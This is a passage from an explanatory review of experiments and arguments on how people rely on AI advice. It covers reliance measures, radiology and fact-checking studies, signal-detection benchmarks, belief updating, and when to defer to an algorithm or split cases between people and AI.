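Schoeffer and colleagues compare two hypothetical explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. Before seeing either, people follow half the advice at random. With one explanation, they follow 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct, which is the worst possible result at that level of reliance. In a study that reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good.

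People can also appear to improve on an AI's answers by luck. If an AI gives ten answers, seven of them right, and a person follows seven at random and reverses the other three, the person has an 18% chance of getting more right than the AI. If the AI gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and the person follows 95 at random and reverses the other five, the chance is 31%.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct. People must follow exactly the correct share to be right every time, but this is a poor target for people who can't tell which advice is correct. In an experiment on predicting reoffending that they re-plot, the AI was right about 67% of the time. One group followed 86% of its advice, which is over-reliance by this definition. The group was right only 61.5% of the time, slightly less than if it had chosen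 at random which 86% to follow. Yet following all of the advice would have raised its accuracy to about 67%.

They also re-plot an experiment with an AI that was right 57.1% of the time. Explanations that highlighted gendered features reduced the share of advice that people followed from 59.6% to 56.5%, which is closer to the AI's accuracy, but people's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%.

### The measures in current use

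Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Reporting over-reliance alone is risky because anything that makes people reject more advice will seem to help. In the example with 100 patients, a doctor who rejected all the advice would have no over-reliance but would be right for only 20 patients.

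Eight of the experiments measured how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI. Campagner and colleagues point out that this doesn't account for what people thought beforehand. A doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis as the AI agrees with it without having relied on it. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, final decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, but an index of how much the advice had increased agreement was no higher than 0.27 in any of the studies.

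The older definition of over-reliance has the same weakness. If a doctor and an AI independently make the same wrong diagnosis and the doctor keeps it, the doctor's decision counts as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' measures avoid this by excluding cases in which the two agreed from the start. Researchers can use these measures, or Guo and colleagues' framework, only if their experiment records people's first answers, as 20 of the 22 experiments did.

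Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the experiments recruited people without relevant expertise and that 7 used a simulated AI. Nearly all measures of appropriate reliance assume a single correct answer to accept or reject, so they are hard to apply to an AI that drafts a letter or a plan.

### What participants need to know

Showing that people made a mistake takes more than a good measure. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024; published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that an experiment can reveal a bias only if it gives participants enough information to identify the best response. Participants have to know their options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score their responses, and they need enough information to work out how likely each outcome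 is.

Their example is an imaginary experiment in which 500 people decide whether to book flights, with an AI predicting delays. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. They know that the AI is right about 80% of flights, and they see its "confidence" in each prediction, but the instructions don't explain exactly what that figure means or say how common delays are. People who see explanations accept more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

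The participants could not work out what to do because they did not know how common delays were. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its warning of a delay is right 80% of the time, and people should act on it. If only a tenth are delayed, the warning is right 31% of the time, and people should book anyway. Participants who guess differently about how common delays are will respond differently to the same warning, and each may be reasoning well.

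Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Only 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge their answers. At least 14 paid a flat fee, which gave participants no financial reason to aim for the researchers' standard.

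Studies that aren't fully specified can still show that an explanation changed what people did, or that people were more accurate with an AI than without one, but they can't show that anyone used the available information badly. In a fully specified experiment, researchers can also look for the step that went wrong. People may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or draw the right one and still choose badly.

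People outside the laboratory rarely know such frequencies and have to rely on experience, so this requirement may seem unfair. Hullman and colleagues reply that relying on participants' experience also tests whether it happens to match the data the researchers chose. If this knowledge matters, researchers should record it, for example by asking people for their own predictions before they see the AI's.

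The ideal reasoner in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis knows how often people and the AI were right in Lai and Tan's experiment, but the participants often did not. Lai and Tan revealed the AI's accuracy in only one of the five conditions that showed its predictions. In the other four, people had no direct way of knowing that the AI was much better than they were at spotting deceptive reviews. Their reliance loss measures how much they could have gained by knowing this, though some of them may have made sensible use of what they did know.

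## How far are people from the rational benchmark?

To work out how an ideal reasoner would have used an algorithm's advice, researchers need to know each person's judgment before and after seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the right answer. They also need enough cases to learn how these four things are related. Few experiments collect all of this. The most detailed is by Agarwal and colleagues, who tested 227 professional radiologists on the records of 324 patients.

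### The radiology experiment

The radiologists looked at chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various medical conditions. The main analysis covers two of them: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, giving four combinations. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so the clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, was private information for the radiologists who saw it.

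Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once, but comparing people with an ideal reasoner required the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. So 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with gaps of at least two weeks to let them forget their earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

One measure of accuracy is how often someone gives a higher probability to a patient with the condition than to a patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A simple statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's scored 0.88. Most radiologists should therefore have gained from seeing the AI's predictions.

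The AI's advice did not make them more accurate on average, although they did use it. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought their own about 18% closer to the AI's. But their average error, measured as the distance between their probability and the right answer of 0 or 1, was 0.226 without the AI and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.003 with it. Seeing the clinical history reduced the error by 4%.

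This average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its probability was intermediate. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. An ideal reasoner can disregard advice that adds nothing, so advice should not make one less accurate on average in any of these groups. The radiologists must have combined the AI's predictions with their own assessments badly, or had wrong beliefs about the two.

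### Weights of 0.26 and 0.88

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the log-odds rule for combining evidence:

log-odds reported with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds

The last term comes from the probability the radiologist gave for the same patient without the AI. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. b and d are the weights the radiologist puts on the two sources. For an ideal reasoner, both are 1, and the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows.

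The formula allows for two kinds of mistake. *Automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias, means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own (b is smaller than d). *Signal dependence neglect* means treating the AI's prediction as independent when it partly repeats one's own evidence. Some overlap was inevitable here because the radiologist and the AI used the same X-ray.

The researchers could not see what a radiologist had noticed in an image, so they estimated the overlap. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the right answer from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones, and tested it on patients left out of the training. They used its predictions as the ideal reasoner's beliefs. They then compared three descriptions of the radiologists, in which radiologists ignored the overlap, allowed for it, or allowed for it and also used what the X-ray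 showed about other conditions.

The description that ignored the overlap fitted far better than the other two. It gave a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 on the radiologist's own (d). AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of a condition by 9 therefore multiplied them by only 1.8, while equally strong evidence from the radiologist multiplied them by 6.9.

### Why ignoring the overlap does the harm

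Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain why its help made some diagnoses worse, because a radiologist who underweights it changes a decision only when an ideal reasoner would change it too. Suppose a radiologist treats patients whose probability of disease is above 50%, and gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. If the AI's evidence should raise the probability from 45% to 69%, the radiologist goes up to 51% and treats the patient, as an ideal reasoner would. If it should raise the probability from 38% to 62%, the radiologist goes up only to 44% and doesn't treat the patient, which is the same decision as without the AI.

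The proof of this result requires radiologists to give their own evidence full weight. With a weight of 0.88, every opinion moves slightly towards 50% whenever the AI is present, which can occasionally change a decision too. A radiologist who treats patients above 33% might go from 32% to 34% without learning anything new. The effect is small, and Agarwal and colleagues set it aside.

Ignoring the overlap is more serious because it can move a person's belief in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, a doctor who had noticed a shadow on an X-ray put the probability of infection at 50%, and an algorithm that had already allowed for the shadow put it at 30%. The doctor should have lowered their estimate to 30%, but treating the two estimates as independent would have raised it to 79%. With weights of 0.26 and 0.88, it would still rise, to 59%.

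Automation neglect therefore reduces the error in this example. If someone persuaded the doctor to give the algorithm more weight without explaining the overlap, the final estimate would get worse.

The data show the same pattern. The researchers sorted the readings by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who ignored the overlap. They compared the actual effect of the AI's help with the effect it would have had on an ideal reasoner. Negative numbers are improvements.

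| The AI's evidence, if one ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and looks no stronger than it is | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Points the right way but looks too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

With these shares as weights, the ideal reasoner's error falls by about 0.08, roughly a third of the radiologists' average error. The radiologists' own error hardly changes. Not all of the ideal reasoner's reduction comes from the AI's information, because the ideal reasoner also corrects any tendency the radiologists have to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

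Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis. That rule can't explain why the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

### How solid is the radiologists' benchmark?

The "right answer" in this experiment is the opinion of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital. A condition counts as present if the average probability they assign to it is above 50%. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill, so a panel was probably the best choice. But for about 30% of the verdicts, the panel's average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

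The AI's ranking depends on the choice of panel. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists when judged against the five experts, but only 43% when judged against the average opinion of the other participants. The two standards disagree on only 11% of cases, which was enough to cause this drop. The participants' own average may favour them unfairly, since it reflects their habits. Still, anyone who cites the 78% figure should add that it depends on these five experts.

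The finding that the AI gave no average benefit is more robust. Under the alternative standards, its help changed the average error by between -0.006 and +0.019, and the contrast between confident and uncertain predictions stayed broadly the same.

The weights are less stable. In one check, the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities, replacing each with how often the panel found the condition in cases given that probability. The weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence fell to 0.64. Of the three descriptions, the one in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fit best, but the gap between the two weights, which defines automation neglect, had almost disappeared. I therefore trust the finding about overlap more than the figure of 0.26.

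Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI. Wrong beliefs are quite likely. The instructions described the AI's overall accuracy and showed 50 X-rays with its predictions, but a radiologist could not learn from them how often the AI adds something to a diagnosis a person has already made. The AI's probabilities also seem to have been too high. They averaged 31% in the first part of the experiment, while the panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took 30% literally would have treated it as a warning, although it was close to the AI's average. By the standard Hullman and colleagues set for such experiments, the results show how much radiologists could gain from knowing the AI better, which is a weaker claim than saying they reason irrationally.

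Financial incentives made no significant difference to accuracy. With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate on average. Experience and unaided skill did not reliably predict who would gain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a follow-up by Martin (2026), *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

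### The fact-checking experiment

Two of the same researchers then ran an experiment in which people knew much more about the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person assessed 30 statements and could search the web. Next to each statement was the probability that it was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a language model that had no web access in this experiment. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, explained to participants what that meant, and tested their understanding. After every answer, participants learned whether the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict and had a chance of another $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own probability estimates.

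Participants were right about 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, and so was no help, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by adopting its answer.

A second experiment compared several ways of presenting the AI's probabilities. People judged 68.9% of statements correctly without the AI and 72.3% with it, so unlike the radiologists, they clearly benefited from its help. A likely reason is that their unaided assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). People could look things up and the model could not, whereas the radiologists and their AI had studied the same image.

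To see how much better people could have done, the researchers trained a statistical classifier on the AI's probability and each person's final assessment. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people across both experiments. At least 7.7% of people's wrong verdicts therefore came from combining the evidence badly. The true share could be higher, because people knew things that their final assessments don't fully reveal.

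### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI?

A person who gives an AI too little influence may underrate the AI or overrate themselves, and the weight of advice is low in both cases. The second fact-checking experiment can separate these causes because each participant assessed some statements with the AI's probability and others knowing only the overall share of true statements. Assessments made without the AI's probability reflected only the participants' own evidence, and the researchers could compare them with how often such statements were true. The researchers matched these assessments with those made with the AI's probability to estimate how people combined their own evidence with the AI's.

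The main problem was overconfidence. People's assessments rose much too steeply with their own evidence, but almost as steeply as they should have with the AI's. Correcting only their response to their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting only their response to the AI and 2.2 points for reasoning ideally. There are also signs of overconfidence in the raw answers, since 29% of the statements that people in the first experiment rated as certainly false were true.

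The table shows the weights from both studies. With a weight of 1.6, a person who starts at even odds and sees evidence that justifies a probability of 75% ends up at 85%.

| Who is combining the evidence | Weight on the AI's evidence | Weight on own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Radiologists, recalibrated | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 |

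Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky see a stark contrast with the radiologists, who underweighted the AI but were not overconfident. They suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice.

The contrast comes partly from different definitions. The radiology study defines automation neglect as giving the AI less weight than oneself. By that definition the fact-checkers show it too, since they give the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The fact-checking study instead compares each weight with 1. It also recalibrates people's own assessments before calculating the weights, so the third row of the table is the fairer comparison. In that row, the radiologists still show no overconfidence, but they give both sources too little weight, by similar amounts.

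The two groups also received different information. The fact-checkers knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and were shown the correct answer after each response. The radiologists had neither advantage, and their lower weight on the AI may reflect reasonable doubt about what its figures meant. Testing the explanation based on expertise would require giving professionals and amateurs the same task and the same information about the AI.

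The split between overconfidence and distrust comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. It relies on the strong assumptions that everyone combines evidence in the same way and that seeing the AI's probability changes people's own evidence only by changing how hard they work. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. But this barely affected the quality of their own evidence, except on the few statements that the AI rated below 25%, where their own evidence would have led to the right verdict 2.7 percentage points less often. Spending less time on a statement may well be sensible when the AI's probability nearly settles the answer.

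### Signal detection with an automated aid

Psychologists who study automation have a simpler way to calculate the benchmark. In a signal-detection task, a person decides between two possibilities, such as whether or not a suitcase contains a weapon. If researchers give the person and an automated aid independent evidence, and know how accurate each is alone, they can calculate how accurate the pair should be under various rules for combining their judgments.

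The next table does this for a person who, working alone, is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time. It assumes that both answers are equally common and that the evidence follows normal distributions.

| Rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 80.0% |
| Toss a coin at every disagreement | 86.5% |
| Always follow the aid | 93.0% |
| Ideal use of an aid that gives only a yes or no | 93.9% |
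| Equal weight on both, with an aid that shows how strong its evidence is | 94.9% |
| Ideal use of an aid that shows how strong its evidence is | 95.5% |

With a yes-or-no aid, the ideal reasoner needs stronger evidence before contradicting the aid, and does so in only one case in 40. This improves the result by less than one percentage point over always following the aid. The coin-tosser contradicts the aid in one case in eight and loses more than six points.

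*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) made such a comparison. Participants judged which colour dominated in images of dots, with help from a 93% reliable aid. Their performance was compared with that of seven rules for combining a person's judgement with the aid's. It came closest to that of the two least efficient rules, whether the aid gave a plain verdict or a graded one.

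Later experiments gave similar results with more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people performed about as well as if they had deferred to the aid half the time, far below the ideal. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people used an aid equally poorly when deciding whether two photographs showed the same face.

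A general reluctance to take advice does not easily explain these results. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people working with an automated aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. But human partners can often tell each other how sure they are, so the difference may not come from a dislike of machines.

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People made nearly ideal use of the worst aid and very inefficient use of the best. Both results could occur if people mostly stick to their own judgement, however good the aid is. For the person in the table, ideal use of a 60% aid raises accuracy only from 80% to 80.7%, so ignoring it sacrifices almost no accuracy. Ideal use of a 96% aid raises accuracy to 96.3%, and someone who mostly sticks to their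 own judgement misses nearly all of that gain.

### When people have to learn how good the AI is

Outside such experiments, people rarely know an AI's accuracy and have to learn it from experience. There is a benchmark for this too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy change after each right or wrong answer with the change that Bayes' rule requires:

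change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (strength of the initial belief + answers seen so far)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the strength of the initial belief is the number of past cases it is worth. Someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, with a strength of 10 cases, should lower that estimate by 0.7/11, or about 6 percentage points, when its first answer is wrong. With a strength of only 2 cases, the right reduction is 23 points. A person who drops by 15 points has overreacted if the strength is 10 and underreacted if it is 2, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers measure the initial belief.

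In this experiment, the researchers inferred the strength of people's starting beliefs from people's predictions of how much one right or one wrong answer would change their minds. Such predictions do not always give a usable figure. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis that uses a similar benchmark, uses a default strength of 10 cases for some sets of answers and leaves 64 others unclassified because the estimates failed its checks. This benchmark measures whether people are consistent with their own starting beliefs, which may be very inaccurate.

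*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies how people respond to an AI's recommendations when they don't know how it produces them. (A DGP is a data-generating process.) In 60,252 pairs of beliefs, recorded before and after a recommendation, people who were already nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, they changed their beliefs a lot, and by more than people with intermediate beliefs did.

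Bayes' rule predicts the small response to agreement, measured in percentage points, because someone at 95% has little room to rise. The large response to disagreement is more surprising. A recommendation that is four times as likely when it is right as when it is wrong should move someone from 50% to 80%, but if it contradicts a belief held at 95%, it should lower that belief only to 83%. Someone who is really 95% sure should also suspect that an AI that disagrees is a poor one. Large movements make sense for people who know that they are often wrong when they feel certain, as the fact-checkers were when 29% of the statements they rated "certainly false" turned out to be true.

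Long experience changes how people use an AI, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they began using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. We can't tell whether they were getting closer to the ideal without calculating how often they should have rejected its findings.

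### Where the experiments agree

In the radiology, fact-checking and signal-detection experiments, people responded to the AI but still did worse than they could have with the same information. They gave their own judgement too much weight relative to the AI's, although the recalibrated estimates make this much less certain for radiologists. The findings on the cause are inconsistent. It may be overconfidence, doubts about the AI, or failure to notice that the AI repeats what they already know.

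In these studies, people also lost the most accuracy when the AI's advice was most useful. The fact-checkers did worse than the AI when it was confident. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but remained less accurate on those cases than the AI alone. This is partly arithmetic, as with the 96% aid, because people have more accuracy to lose when the advice is better.

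It also means that the shortfall could grow as AI improves, even if people behave as before. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model in mid-2026, by assuming that people would respond to any given probability as they had in 2024. On a sample of 5,000 statements, people shown GPT-4o's probabilities would be right 74.1% of the time, slightly more than the model alone (73.3%). Sol with web access is right 86.4% of the time, but people shown its probabilities would be right only 83.0% of the time.

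## When is it right to follow the algorithm every time?

If people who see an algorithm's advice end up less accurate than the algorithm, the obvious remedy is to have them follow it every time. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from this rule except perhaps time, but real people might gain a lot because their exceptions can do more harm than good.

### The case against exceptions

In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002) defend relying almost entirely on statistical prediction rules, formulas that predict an outcome from a few measured facts. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, adds up points for twelve facts about an offender to predict further violence.

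The case for following a rule every time starts with the track record of such rules. In 1996, Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a rule's on the same cases, where the rule never had more information than the experts. The rule was clearly better in 64 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and there was little difference in the other 64.

If a rule is more reliable than an expert, it is also more likely to be right when the two disagree, so an expert who regularly overrules it will lose accuracy unless they pick the right exceptions. In experiments that Bishop and Trout cite, people who were free to override a rule predicted worse than the rule alone, which supports Meehl's warning about false exceptions. Confidence is a poor guide to when an exception is right. In one study of general knowledge, people who put the odds that they were right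 at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. Experience may not correct this overconfidence. For example, a manager who hires after interviews never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, call it absurd to allow no exceptions at all, though readers sometimes draw that conclusion from the argument above. A colleague of theirs developed a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse will reoffend, and agreed that users should correct it if it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending. Bishop and Trout advise resisting an override until well past the point where it seems reasonable, and returning to the rule for the next case.

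They allow experts more freedom to depart from a rule when they have a well-tested theory of why it works. Doctors understand why three of the four inputs to one prostate cancer rule predict how far the disease has spread, so they may recognise a patient for whom the rule will fail. Nobody has a comparable theory for most of the facts in the violence guide.

An unfamiliar setting is a weaker reason to override an algorithm than it seems. The violence guide was developed on Canadian psychiatric patients, and Bishop and Trout knew of no test of it on offenders in India. The guide might be less accurate there, but an expert's judgement might be less accurate there too.

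The evidence for following a rule is stronger in some cases than in others. In the 64 studies that found little difference between experts and rules, always following the rule was about as good as always following the expert, and some mixture of the two might have beaten both. Counting which side won doesn't show whether the experts and the rules made the same mistakes.

A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book containing this chapter, Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, mostly considers only two habits: overriding a rule whenever one expects to do better, and never overriding it. People can also set themselves a stricter test for when to override.

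Suppose that in 10 months out of 100, an event the shop's algorithm can't detect changes sales by 10 coats. The manager's typical error is 10 coats, the algorithm's is 6 in ordinary months, and their errors are independent. Always following the algorithm gives a mean squared error of 46. If the manager suspects an event in 30 months, including the 10 real ones, and uses their own forecast each time, the error rises to 55. If the manager switches only when there is written proof of an event, which occurs for six real events and one false alarm, the error falls to 44.5. This is only slightly better than always following the algorithm, but the stricter test avoids nearly all the harm from false alarms.

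Another option is to allow overrides in only one direction. The blogger MacIver (2011) considers a rule that decides which patients with a possible heart attack get a place in hospital. If the hospital has spare places, doctors could add patients but not remove any. Everyone the rule selects would still be admitted, however bad the doctors' judgement is, and some of the added patients may really be having a heart attack.

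### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should defer completely to human experts. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises Linda Zagzebski's preemption thesis, which holds that someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all their own reasons on the question. Unlike Zagzebski, Jennifer Lackey sees an expert as an adviser whose opinion people should weigh with their other evidence.

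In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption. They argue that an authority's belief probably results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence, so the layperson should stop relying on that evidence directly, much as one stops relying directly on a thermometer after learning that someone else has read it more carefully.

This argument fits some algorithms well. A doctor who has noticed a shadow on an X-ray should not count it again if the algorithm has already made the best use of the same image. But if the doctor also knows that the patient takes a drug the algorithm has no data on, the argument does not apply to that fact, and the doctor should take it into account.

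Even when a manager and an algorithm read the same sales history, their mistakes can differ enough that the manager's estimate still deserves some weight. This holds as long as the correlation between their errors is below A/J, the algorithm's typical error divided by the manager's. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz reject preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own. Their argument is formal and uses assumptions from reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified when they come from a reliable process.

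For yes-or-no questions, preemption can lead to the right decision but the wrong degree of confidence. If a doctor and a more accurate algorithm each give only a yes or no, the doctor should always follow the algorithm, but the doctor's own answer is still evidence about whether the algorithm is right. A doctor who discarded that answer would lose this evidence, which matters if there is time to order another test.

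Another objection is that preemption would make people accept absurd advice. *Preemptive Authority* replies that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject an expert judgement, since some outrageous judgements are true, but that laypeople have other grounds for rejecting some of them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, likewise defends a narrower thesis that permits disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. Grounds for rejecting an algorithm's absurd advice are often easy to find. If it forecasts sales of 40,000 coats for a shop that has never sold more than 200 in a month, the manager has good evidence of a data error and can stop treating the algorithm as an authority until someone fixes the error.

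### The best policy for someone who misweights advice

An ideal reasoner who sees an algorithm's advice never does worse on average than the algorithm, because they can always copy it. For anyone else, the useful comparison is between following the algorithm every time and using its advice as they actually would.

Because error grows with the squared distance from the best weight, always following (a weight of 1) beats a person's usual weight if that weight is further from the best one than 1 is. When the best weight is between one half and 1, this happens if

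usual weight < 2 × best weight − 1

The table applies this to a manager whose typical error is 10 coats.

| Algorithm's typical error | Error correlation | Best weight on the algorithm | Always following is better if the usual weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 coats | 0 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 6 coats | 0 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 6 coats | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 3 coats | 0 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A manager who usually gives advice a weight of one third should always follow the algorithm in the last three rows. In the first row, this manager does better to keep the usual weight, even though the algorithm is more accurate and the weight is much too low. A manager who usually gives advice a weight of 0.7 should switch to always following the algorithm only in the last row. The right policy therefore depends on both the person and the algorithm, and it can change if the person learns to use advice better.

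### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

Following an algorithm every time is one way to limit the damage from giving its advice the wrong weight. An organisation can also let the algorithm decide some cases and people decide the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in the fact-checking study. In the best policy they found, the AI decides alone unless its probability that a statement is true lies between 33% and 69%. People decide the remaining cases and see the AI's probability. The next table compares this policy with others. Human time is averaged over all statements, including those that no person sees.

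| Who decides | Right verdicts | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat full automation. It also beat giving people advice on every statement, and took less than half as much of their time. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The AI's probability is most informative when it is close to 0% or 100%, but the AI decides those cases itself. People would mostly see advice such as "55% likely to be true", which can't help much.

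Human judgment made the best policy 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, because people were better than the AI at judging statements for which its confidence was low.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar division for the radiology study but did not test it in a new experiment. They counted a cost of $10 for each case a radiologist reads, with or without the AI's probability, because seeing the probability saved hardly any time. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

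How often a radiologist is worth paying depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs $100, a radiologist who costs $10 per case has to prevent the equivalent of at least one miss per 10 cases. If a miss costs $10,000, one per 1,000 is enough. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case when a miss costs less than $100. When a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's probability.

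An ideal reasoner should work jointly with the AI on many more cases once a miss costs over $100. Yet even at $10,000 a miss, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because an ideal reasoner would reach the same decision and the $10 would be wasted. So it can be right to follow an algorithm without checking it either because people may make its answers worse or because they may agree with it so reliably that asking them wastes time.

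Compared with radiologists working alone, the most accurate division reduces the harm from wrong decisions and saves about $4.90 per case. However, the calculation treats one condition at a time. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for one condition can check for others with little extra effort, which would make human reading more worthwhile than calculated here. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

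Better AI reduces the value of human checks. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, the fact-checking study predicts that the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Human help would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. At 45 seconds per check, each additional right verdict would take about 26 minutes of human work, up from about 15. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

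The estimate for Sol is also uncertain because the answer key contains errors. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. As an AI improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes will come from flaws in the key, which makes it harder to measure what people can add.

### When a team can beat both of its members

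A division of cases works only if each side is better at some of them. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove several results of this kind. They sort cases into types and assume that, within each type, the team's average loss lies between the person's and the algorithm's. The team then cannot beat both of its members if

- the person and the algorithm each have the same loss on every type of case,
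- one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or
- the person's influence on the final decision is the same for every type.

In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. In both versions below, the doctors have a quarter of the influence for the first type and three quarters for the second.

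| Version | Doctors' error by type | Algorithm's error by type | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest differences | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Large differences | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |

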